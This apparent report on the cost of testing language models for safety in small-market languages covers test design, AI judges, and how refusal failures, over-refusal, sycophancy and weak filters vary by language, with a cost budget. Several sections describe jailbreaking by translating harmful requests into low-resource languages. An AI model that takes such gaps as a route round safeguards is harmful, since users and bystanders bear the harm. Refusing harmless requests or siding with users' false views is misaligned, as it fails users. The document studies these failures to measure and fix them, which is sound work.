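# The economics of safety testing for languages with small commercial markets

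## Small-market languages and what a safety test involves

A small-market language is a language whose speakers bring an AI developer little revenue, however many of them there are. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell the same large language model, a program that learns to write from vast amounts of text, to speakers of hundreds of languages. They test and adjust its safety mainly in English and a few other large languages. Adding another language costs money, and the economic question is who has a reason to pay for it.

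A safety evaluation tests whether a model gives harmful answers or fails to refuse harmful requests. The tester sends the model hundreds of prompts, such as requests for help laundering money or finding a stranger's home address, and counts how often the model gives help it should have refused. A test in Telugu takes the same steps as a test in English, plus translation, and most of the difficulty is in the translation and grading.

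### The steps of a test

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe one such test from start to finish. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, working with government testers from seven other countries and the European Union. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, from French and Japanese to Kiswahili and Telugu.

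The testers first took 699 English requests from existing collections and produced over 6,000 translations, partly by machine, with native speakers checking the results. The Cantonese machine translations needed heavy rewriting because they kept slipping into Mandarin. Even a faithful translation can make a bad test. One request tested for copyright violation using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the poem has been out of copyright since 2016, so helping with the request was not a violation.

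Test-makers can also write requests from scratch in the language being tested instead of translating them. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research lab Cohere Labs paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to do this. The speakers also labeled each harm as global or local, where a local harm depends on a particular culture or history. Most test-makers translate, and according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asia, their tests therefore lack local unsafe content.

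Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, try a middle way. A program replaces the harmful phrase in an English request with a labelled gap, translates the rest, and then fills the gap in the new language, where possible with something local, such as the name of an extremist movement. They do this partly because a well-behaved model will often refuse to translate a harmful request.

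The next step is running the model, which is the easy part. The one complication is that a model can give different answers to the same request. Vij and colleagues ran the test once per language, after repeated trials in English and Japanese gave consistent enough results.

Putting 699 requests to two models in ten languages produces nearly 14,000 answers to grade, which is why testers use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of people. The joint exercise used both an AI judge and human graders, and they disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was 15.0 percent for Telugu and 18.9 percent for Japanese, so an AI judge can be unreliable even in a language with plentiful data. In a typical disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the AI judge passed it.

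Some answers are neither safe nor unsafe. One of the models, asked in Telugu whether a certain man was someone's biological parent, produced incoherent text about a film star and drifted into English. Nobody could misuse that answer, but it is little evidence that the model's safeguards work. The graders added a "not applicable" label for such cases. Without that label, a model can be scored as safe because it handles the language badly.

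Testers also economise on human grading. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 3 percent of the answers, reading them in English through Google Translate. This can catch a judge that labels inconsistently, but not harm that the translation has removed.

The last step is to compare the results with those in English. The basic measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Researchers call it the attack success rate when the requests are meant to defeat the model's safeguards. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 harmful requests in English and to 9 of the same 100 in Hausa, the gap is seven percentage points.

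Small safety tests measure gaps between languages imprecisely. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test close to the minimum size: 100 requests, machine translation into five languages including Bengali, and a small AI judge. On one group of 50 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English, but the confidence interval extended to 7.1 percent, so the result is consistent both with a model that never fails and with one that fails once in fifteen requests.

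A model could score perfectly on all this by refusing everything, so a proper test also measures over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, answered well under 1 percent of their translated harmful requests, but it also refused 31.8 percent of the harmless ones. The true share may be lower, since human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels.

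What comes out at the end is a single-model baseline: a safety score for one version of one model at one time.

### From a test to a repair

Safety tuning is further training that changes how a model responds to harmful or sensitive requests. After a test shows where the model fails, the developer assembles examples of how it should have responded. These pair harmful requests with refusals, and similar-looking harmless requests with useful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse anything containing an alarming word. The gap-filling method of Neuwinger and colleagues produces both kinds of request from one template. For example, changing one phrase turns a question about buying an illegal drug into a question about buying cough syrup.

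Safety training needs examples of good answers. For Aya 101, an older model covering 101 languages, Cohere Labs had a "teacher" model write safe responses to harmful requests and trained Aya on them. Peppin and colleagues report that harmful answers to hostile requests then fell by 78 to 89 percent, as judged by human experts. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve a current model that starts out safer.

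After tuning, the developer tests the model again on requests that were not used in training. Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,500 English requests, used 2,000 for training and held back 500 for testing, and kept every translation and variant in the same set as its original. If they had split the translations at random, the Hausa version of a training request could have ended up in the test and inflated the score.

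Safety testing would not need repeating in each language if safety tuning in English carried over completely. Cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learned in one language carries over to its behaviour in another, does occur for safety but is patchy, so the number of languages in a test matters.

Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages, though Neuwinger and colleagues cover 60. XSafety, which *BabelSafe* (2026) identifies as the first multilingual safety test, covers ten. MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 harmful requests, also covers ten, as did the Singapore-led exercise. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers twelve South Asian languages. Tests of general ability cover far more languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) includes more than twice the 83 languages in an earlier collection.

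A typical safety test covers 10 or 20 languages. People speak about 7,000, but many of those have few speakers and little written use. Peppin and colleagues put the number with easily available data at around 1,500. That is a fairer comparison, and a typical test covers about 1 percent of them.

### Speakers, data and revenue

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three properties of a language, which are having few speakers, little data and little revenue. The usual label, low-resource language, refers only to a shortage of digital text or labelled data (examples that people have marked, say, as harmful or harmless) for training and testing models. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) adds that the available data tends to be of poor quality.

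The five languages below show how far the properties diverge. Figures are rounded, and incomes are national output per person, in US dollars, for the countries where most speakers live.

| Language | Speakers | Digital text and labelled data | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | well over 200 million | moderate in total, thin per speaker | under $3,000 (Bangladesh, India) |
| Hausa | 94 million | little | $1,000 to $1,500 (Nigeria) |
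| Quechua | 7 to 8 million | very little | $4,000 to $10,000 (Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru), less for Quechua speakers themselves |
| Maltese | about half a million | small, with help from translated EU law | over $40,000 (Malta) |
| Icelandic | about 350,000 | small in total, ample per speaker | over $80,000 (Iceland) |

The figure for Hausa comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which uses the language to make the same point about data. Hausa, Swahili and Zulu have far more speakers than Catalan, Finnish and Swedish but far less digitised text. English accounts for 42.6 percent of the web addresses in a large public web crawl from February 2026, and for 61.1 percent of the training datasets on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models and data.

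Models do worse in languages with little available text. The World Bank puts the average accuracy gap between English and French and 16 African languages at about 45 percentage points, across tasks such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions. That figure probably overstates the current gap, since it comes from a study published in 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The World Bank's figure for Hausa, that ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20 percent of sentences, is probably even more outdated. A footnote to it cites newer work in which recent models, with modest resources, do increasingly well in the 13 official languages of Mali. Both figures measure the models' ability in these languages rather than their safety.

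The data available in a language can also grow without an increase in revenue. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and a national research network signed 15 agreements with broadcasters and government agencies, and the available high-quality audio in Chichewa rose from roughly 35 hours to more than 10,000. Chichewa became much less of a low-resource language, although its speakers had no more money to spend on AI than before.

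Revenue is harder to observe than text or speakers because developers do not normally publish it by language, but incomes and usage give a rough idea. Multiplying the number of speakers by average income gives something over $100 billion a year for Hausa and about $30 billion for Icelandic. But people pay for software out of what is left after food and rent, and a $20 monthly subscription would take about a fifth of an average Nigerian income and 0.3 percent of an Icelandic one. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) show in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that in low-income countries, even a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's budget.

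Usage also rises with national income. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, and 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. These counts leave out every other AI service, so they exaggerate the difference for countries like China, but they are a fair guide to where OpenAI's customers are.

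Some of the low usage may result from poor service in the language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared countries after adjusting for income and demographics, and found that the share of people using AI was about 20 percent lower where the main languages are low-resource. The regression cannot rule out other differences between the countries. If the paper is right that poor service lowers usage, scarce data helps to keep a market small.

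Speakers of Maltese and Icelandic, by contrast, can afford a subscription, but there are few of them, and most also read English well. A subscriber in Valletta who uses an AI assistant in English brings in the same revenue whether or not the developer tests it in Maltese.

Revenue is the relevant measure here because it most directly affects a company's decision to pay for a test. The number of speakers indicates how many people a weak safeguard could affect, and the amount of data indicates how hard the test will be to build and grade, but neither is income for the developer. The World Bank describes the same problem in mobile internet, where some 300 million people live without coverage, partly because extending a network to a poor, thinly populated region is expensive and earns little.

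### Three terms from economics

Translating and checking 699 test requests is a fixed cost, meaning that it does not depend on how many people speak the language. It takes about as much work for Icelandic as for Hausa, although Hausa has some 270 times as many speakers to spread the cost over.

A spillover, which economists call an externality, is a benefit or harm that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. When a household burns cheap wet firewood, the smoke drifts into the home of a neighbor who had no part in the sale. Likewise, if a model writes a convincing scam message in Bengali, someone who has never used the model can lose their savings.

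A public good is something that people can use without using it up, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A published set of test requests in Quechua is a public good because once one organisation has paid for it, every developer can download it. A set that its maker keeps private is not, since the maker can charge for access.

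## How safety differs between languages

Developers accept that safety carries over only unevenly from English to other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, writes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little data. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The size of the gap is disputed, and so is whether it always favours English.

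### The size of the gap

In the widest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) put harmful requests to ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To separate the effect of language from a model's general weaknesses, Migone counted only the requests that the model had handled safely in English. After translation, each model answered between 21.9 and 44.4 percent of those requests unsafely.

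Migone's count leaves out requests that the model answers in English but refuses in translation, so the overall rise in unsafe answers is smaller than 22 to 44 percentage points. Chance can also inflate the figure, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Some requests that it refused in English would have got a harmful answer on a second try in English. The measure is useful for assessing the risk from attackers, who can pick whichever language works, but for a Yoruba speaker who simply uses the model, the overall rate of unsafe responses in Yoruba matters more.

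An earlier account, Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), gives plain differences from a test of the same design, with ten models, 79 languages and about 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 per model and language. In the worst-affected group of models, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points after translation. For other models, it rose by about 15 points, or by 6 to 9. In the last group, it rose by less than 6 points, but only because those models also gave unsafe answers at a high rate in English.

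Welo Data sells language data and multilingual evaluation to AI developers, and Welo Data (2026) names Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company gains if developers believe the gap is large. That is a reason to check the method rather than dismiss the result. The paper also discloses two weaknesses, discussed below, that hurt the company's sales case. The models are not new either, since the company was already publicising its findings in November 2025, eleven months before the paper appeared (Welo Data, 2025).

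Other tests give lower figures. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the small test described earlier, used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. When the same 75 requests were made in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3 percent. Because the model handled every English request safely, this figure is directly comparable with Migone's, and it is less than half of Migone's lowest. It is also far below the 79 percent that *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported for an older model. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested five commercial chatbots in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and found that translating a single harmful request was ineffective, though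 their harder tests were more effective.

### Why the models change places

It is also unclear whether the tests agree on which models are safest, because even in Migone's data the ranking depends on which English requests are included in the score.

The choice of requests to score can change which model looks safer after translation. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English, while model B refuses only the 60 most blatant, all of which A also refuses. After translation, A fails to refuse 12 of those 60 and 21 of the 35 subtler ones, while B fails to refuse 15 of its 60. If each model's score covers every request it refused in English, A's failure rate is 35 percent (33 of 95) and B's is 25 percent, so B looks safer. If the score covers only the 60 requests that both models refused in English, A's rate drops to 20 percent and A looks safer. The first method penalises A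 for refusing subtler requests in English that B did not refuse.

Both versions are reasonable attempts to measure the same thing. Migone scored the same set of answers in three ways, each conditional on safety in English, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. A buyer choosing a model for use in Hausa could not rely on such a ranking, and a developer that published only one of the scores could choose the one that made its model look best.

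The order of the languages is uncertain for a different reason. Unsafe answers cluster in certain language families, and the ten models broadly agree on which. In the earlier account, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 percent higher in Niger-Congo languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, and in Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. But machine translation is poor in many of the same languages and sometimes garbles the requests, which may partly explain the low safety scores. Migone could not separate the effect of translation from real differences in safety in the ordering that the models share.

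Garbled translations may explain why a whole family of languages looks unsafe, but they are unlikely to explain why one model does much worse there than another. All ten models received the same translations, yet they differed in which languages gave them the most trouble. Those differences remained under every control that Migone applied.

### Models that do worse in English

The main evidence against a simple English advantage comes from a Stanford University study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent the 315 MultiJail requests to commercial models in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations, each pairing one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million answers in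 all. An AI judge graded them, and on a sample of 300 its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human graders at least 93 percent of the time.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results by model family, with unsafe-response rates averaged over all ten languages.

| Model family | Unsafe-response rate, lowest to highest configuration | Configurations that did worst in English |
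|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% to 3.0% | all 4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2% to 6.6% | none |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5% to 11.8% | none |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3% to 28.1% | all 16 |

Grok has the largest reversal. Its configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Poor comprehension of Bengali does not appear to explain the difference. The team classed only 2.2 percent of Grok's answers as incomprehension, and removing them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

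The 22 configurations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model normally appears four times, once for each randomness setting. The 20 Grok and DeepSeek configurations therefore amount to about five models. DeepSeek's reversal is also a difference between small numbers, since its overall rate is about 3 percent. When the team repeated the exercise on XSafety, another set of requests, 22 configurations again did worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones, so the direction of the gap depends partly on which requests the tester uses.

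Other work also finds that the effect of language on safety varies by model. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models in English and 59 other languages and found that a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. On one set of requests, Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave no harmful answers in English but gave them 13.7 percent of the time in translation. Replacing generic details in the requests with local ones made Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, less safe in all eight languages the paper shows as examples, but made most of the other models safer in most languages.

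Nobody has a good explanation of why some models do worse in English. MultiJail's requests were written in English, so the wording may work better in that language. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation and suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the two senior researchers on their paper, acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among many other funders, so this side of the dispute also has commercial ties.

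### Separating the model from the language

A raw unsafe-response rate combines failures with different causes. A model may fail on a Swahili request because it tends to answer unsafely in any language, because it handles Swahili badly, or because that request was translated oddly. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who answered questions of different difficulty. They treat the model as the pupil, each harmful request as a question, and a safe answer as a correct one.

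For each model, request and language, the method adds up a score:

*(the model's general robustness + its adjustment for this language) − (the request's hardness in English + the language's general difficulty + an extra gap for this request in this language)*

The score converts into a probability of a safe answer. A score of 0 means 50 percent, 1 means 73 percent and 2 means 88 percent. (The full version also multiplies the score by a weight, because some requests distinguish careful models from careless ones better than others do.)

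Suppose a model has a robustness of 2.5 and a request has a hardness of 0.5. In English the score is 2, so the model should respond safely 88 percent of the time. If Swahili makes every request harder by 0.5, the score falls to 1.5 and the expected rate to 82 percent. If the model actually responds safely to the Swahili request only half the time, its score is 0, which is 1.5 lower than expected. The method assigns this gap to the request if most other models also do poorly on it in Swahili, or to the model if it does poorly on many Swahili requests that others handle well.

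The team cannot tell from the data alone whether Swahili is harder in general or whether many requests happen to be harder in Swahili. To separate the two, it picks 40 requests that behave nearly alike in all ten languages and uses them as fixed points. It also assumes that most of the extra gaps are close to zero unless the answers clearly show otherwise. Both choices are sensible, but other choices were possible, and the team describes its way of picking the fixed points as a rule of thumb.

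On this analysis, Grok's non-reasoning versions are weak in general and slightly stronger outside English. The result for low-resource languages is less reassuring than the count of 22 alone. After allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44 percent of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34 percent in Swahili, against 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. These shares exclude the 40 fixed points. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing and sometimes answering the same request. So a model can do better on average in Javanese than in English and still fail unexpectedly on more requests.

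Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in these extra gaps, which seems to contradict Migone. Both can be right, because MultiJail uses human translators and fairly large languages, whereas Migone's study covers much smaller ones, and the earlier account describes commercial machine translation. Even with human translation, native speakers found problems in 11 percent of the translations they rated. In one of the worst, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming it.

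The method also has some predictive power. Given a safe and an unsafe answer in a language the team had left out of the data, the statistical model identified the safe one 87.5 percent of the time. This is not enough reason for a developer to skip some languages and estimate their results, because a safety test has to measure how many failures occur, which is harder to predict than which answers are more likely to fail.

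### Missed harm and needless refusal

Over-refusal also varies by language. *IndicSafe*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, tested models in South Asian languages for both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Researchers wrote 500 requests in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, 125 of them harmless, and native speakers translated them into twelve languages with over 1.2 billion speakers combined. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, of which an AI judge rated 50.5 percent safe, 18.7 percent unsafe, 18.4 percent refusals and 12.4 percent ambiguous.

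The unsafe share is a percentage of all answers, including those to harmless requests, so the rate on harmful requests alone is probably higher, perhaps around 25 percent. The models differed widely. Qwen1.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave unsafe answers 49.5 percent of the time. The judge rated 84 percent of Grok-3's answers safe, while Claude Sonnet refused 27 percent of requests. Some models refused harmless requests more often in the less-resourced scripts, which makes the product worse for people who use those scripts without making it safer.

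Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a request got the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8 percent of the time, which they take as evidence that safety judgments are unstable across languages. The judgments are unstable, but agreement across all twelve languages is a demanding standard. If each version of a request independently had an 84 percent chance of getting its usual label, all twelve would agree only about 12 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement also comes from the judge, whose agreement with bilingual reviewers was good but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model that gives its usual result in five out of six languages is still unreliable, but much less so than the 12.8 percent figure suggests.

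Two models can also respond to a change of language in opposite ways. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5 percent of a set of unsafe requests in English, 80.6 percent in Bengali and 69.5 percent in Turkish. A second model refused unsafe requests at much the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4 percent of harmless requests in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the eleven other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports that two models with nearly identical refusal rates can lose very different amounts of usefulness through safety training, and that the loss varies by language. It attributes much of this to training recipes that developers designed mainly around English.

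In several African languages, models often avoid harm for the wrong reason. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in ten African languages, five of them West African (Hausa, Igbo, Twi, Wolof and Yoruba). Its scenarios are set in particular countries and cover subjects such as a local political grievance. Native speakers checked that each one was realistic. Every scenario comes with two harmless and two harmful requests, so a model cannot pass by reacting to the subject alone. There are about 2,000 requests per language.

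They found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their Wolof or Oromo was too poor to be useful, much like the incoherent Telugu answer in the Singapore-led exercise. That protection disappears once a model becomes competent in the language. If the next version writes good Wolof but nobody has taught it what to refuse in Wolof, it may well be more dangerous than the current one.

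### Filters in African languages

Many developers add a second safeguard, a separate model that flags harmful requests or answers. Researchers call it a guardian or guardrail model, referred to here as a filter. A filter can fail in a language even when the chatbot itself refuses properly in that language, so filter results are weak evidence of what users receive.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters and seven general-purpose models in ten African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu. The test drew on questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. AI models used these questions to write sets of rules for good answers, and conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke the rules. Each filter and model under test had to judge whether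 the chatbot had followed them. The researchers ran the test entirely in English, then with only the conversation in an African language, and finally with both the conversation and the rules in that language.

The table below shows F1 scores for five of the fifteen models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested. An F1 score combines the share of violations a filter caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

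| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general-purpose) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (filter) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (filter) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (filter) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Nearly every model did worse outside English, and the English scores poorly predicted how much worse. Llama-3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 120B scored less than four points apart in English but more than 24 apart in the African languages. PolyGuard, a model trained on many languages, had no gap, but its English score was so low that this isn't very reassuring.

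Some of the drop in the last column may come from the translations. The team used Google Translate, which translated conversations better than lists of rules. On an automatic quality scale of 0 to 100, Igbo conversations averaged 92 and Igbo rules only 43. The team discarded every pair in which either part scored below 70, along with all of an eleventh language, Tumbuka. That was the right thing to do, but it left the fewest test items in the languages that machines translate worst, with 98 in Igbo and 39 in Nyanja, compared with 435 in Swahili.

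*AfriGuard* supports the finding with a simpler task, sorting requests into safe and unsafe. Azime and colleagues report that nearly half of the specialised filters had F1 scores of about 53 or less in the African languages. The test contains roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, so a filter that guessed at random would score about 50. A company that buys a filter to protect its Hausa-speaking customers may therefore get almost no protection. General-purpose models did better.

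### Which languages do worse

Researchers usually attribute differences in safety between languages to a shortage of data, which is roughly right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models side with a user whose opinion is false or harmful. In each of 38 languages, the researchers gave the models two prewritten replies, one agreeing with the user and one declining to, and recorded which reply the model rated as more probable. All six models favoured the agreeing reply more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in large languages. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages.

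In the study by Shah and colleagues, Sarvam-M did slightly better in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in large languages. Google's Gemma 3 did less than one point worse there. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on whether the developer covered a language in training, and that a bigger model alone won't close it. The evidence fits that view, though the study tested which of two prepared replies a model preferred, not what it would write. For Qwen 2.5, the gap was also about as large on neutral subjects as on dangerous ones, so some of it is probably general weakness in the language rather than a failure of safety training.

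The amount of text available in a language explains much less of the difference between models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives Swahili refusal rates for three open models of similar size: 22.9 percent for Qwen2.5, 38.6 percent for Llama 3.1 and 86.2 percent for Gemma 2. In Dutch, all three had rates of at least 85 percent. The amount of Swahili text on the web is the same for every developer, so the spread must come largely from what the developers did with it. Languages with plentiful data and prosperous customers do not always get equal treatment either. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers were less safe in Italian than in English, and the Llama model whose refusal rate dropped 17 points in Bengali had a 28-point drop in Turkish.

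The safety gap between languages is therefore real for many models and many languages, but it varies too much to sum up in a single figure, and the published rankings of models and languages are too fragile to rely on. A developer cannot safely infer how its model behaves in Swahili, for example, from that model's score in English or a competitor's score in Swahili. It has to pay for a test in Swahili to find out.

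## What it costs to test and repair one more language

At published prices, a first safety test in one more language costs about $5,300 to $38,500. Repairing the problems it finds and testing again bring the total to about $6,000 to $53,000. Most of the money goes to people who know the language. Running the model costs $1,900 at most.

### Where the work goes

In the joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, Vij and colleagues had a set of 699 English requests to translate. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, 148 asked about private or sensitive information, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some national teams translated only part of the set. The Canadian team, for example, tested 148 requests in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi.

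Writing requests from scratch is a different kind of work, and a developer can't easily hire specialists for it by the hour online. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore for a large red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. They tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes, first in English and then in their own languages (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025). The six from Japan came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024).

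In half a day, the 54 specialists flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. If half a day means four hours, each accepted example took about ten minutes of specialist time, not counting the preparatory workshops or the annotators' time. In an online round the next month, 308 people flagged 3,104 answers and annotators accepted 1,887. Annotators rejected about 40 percent of the submissions in both rounds. IMDA calls this kind of work "very resource-intensive" and is looking for ways to automate it. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), it ran the challenge again in 2026 with over 80 participants from 14 countries, this time to test whether AI apps leak data.

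Reviewers are the scarcest input. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewers for tests on weapons and advanced cyberattacks need both native fluency and knowledge of the relevant chemistry, biology or computer security. Even for ordinary requests, the joint exercise had only one person grading the Farsi answers. In Korean, reviewers often disagreed about answers that were safe but ignored a legal or ethical problem, and the same reviewer could reach a different verdict on a second reading. Reviewers also need good English, because models often switch to it. One of the two models answered in English for 35 percent of the Farsi requests, and one did so for half of the Cantonese requests.

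Running the model costs more in some languages than in others because providers bill by the token, a short piece of text that is often a whole word in English but only a fragment of a word in many other languages. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that using AI in a language other than the major ones can cost up to five times as much as in English. Even at five times the English cost, running the model for testing and repair is still a small expense.

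If the model does badly, other AI models can cheaply write the example answers for safety tuning. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* puts the cost of generating them at $450 to $1,200 for the conventional training methods in its experiments. Having native speakers check the examples can easily cost more.

The developer then has to test again, because tuning can make the model less safe in some languages. One common method, ORPO, roughly halved the average success rate of attacks on Meta's Llama-3-8B across ten languages, from 21.2 to 11.1 percent. But in Swahili, which was not among the training languages, the rate rose from 69.5 to 77.5 percent.

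### A budget for one language

The budget below covers a test of 700 requests, about as many as in the joint exercise. Assuming an average of 40 words per request, that makes 28,000 words to translate.

Translation companies advertise a wide range of prices. Milengo's *Translation Rates in 2026* (2026) gives 10 to 18 cents a word for most good-quality work. Translayte's *How Much Does a Translator Cost in 2026?* gives 10 to 45 cents for African languages such as Swahili and Amharic, and 15 to 50 cents for Icelandic and Quechua. A New Jersey language centre's price list, *Translation Rates* (2025), gives 36 cents for English into Bengali. The budget uses the lowest and highest of these rates, 10 and 50 cents.

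*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) has the best published figure for wages. It reports that professionals earned $19 to $54 an hour translating and culturally adapting material for RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages. The budget also uses those wages for checking and grading. A developer hiring in Nigeria could probably pay less than $19 an hour.

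The budget uses OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Customers who can wait for their results pay half, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Assuming 200 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, an answer in English costs about 4 cents at full price. The low estimate assumes twice as many tokens as in English, one answer per request and the half-price rate. The high estimate assumes five times as many tokens, ten answers per request and the full price. In both estimates, the same model also judges each answer, reading it with 500 tokens of instructions and writing a 300-token verdict.

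The prices per word and per token and the $19 and $54 wages are published figures. The $100 wage for a specialist and all the minutes, hours and numbers of people in the table are assumptions.

| Step | Low | High | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the requests | $2,800 (10 cents a word) | $14,000 (50 cents a word) | Once |
| Native speakers check or adapt them | $665 (3 minutes each, $19 an hour) | $6,300 (10 minutes each, $54 an hour) | Once |
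| A specialist writes the grading rules and trains the graders | $1,080 (20 hours, $54 an hour) | $10,000 (100 hours, $100 an hour) | Once |
| Run the model and the AI judge | $40 | $1,900 | Every release |
| People grade one answer per request | $665 (one grader, 3 minutes, $19 an hour) | $6,300 (two graders, 5 minutes each, $54 an hour) | Every release |
| First test, subtotal | $5,250 | $38,500 | |
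| Prepare and check training examples | $190 (200 checked, 3 minutes each, $19 an hour) | $6,600 (2,000 checked, 3 minutes each, $54 an hour, plus $1,200 to generate answers) | Every repair |
| Run and grade the test again | $705 | $8,200 | Every repair |
| Test, repair and retest, total | $6,145 | $53,300 | |

Every line is a fixed cost, but the developer pays most of the total only once. The developer can reuse the translated requests and grading rules, which cost $4,545 to $30,300, for as long as they stay useful. Testing a new release then costs $705 to $8,200. Testing a second model at the same time, as the joint exercise did, adds the same amount.

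Every cost except the specialist's time also grows with the number of requests. With 700 requests, a tester can measure an unsafe-response rate of 10 percent to within about two percentage points either way. Using a quarter as many requests would cut most costs by about three-quarters but double the margin of error. The smaller test may be precise enough to detect a severe problem in Hausa, but not to tell whether a new release is slightly worse than the old one.

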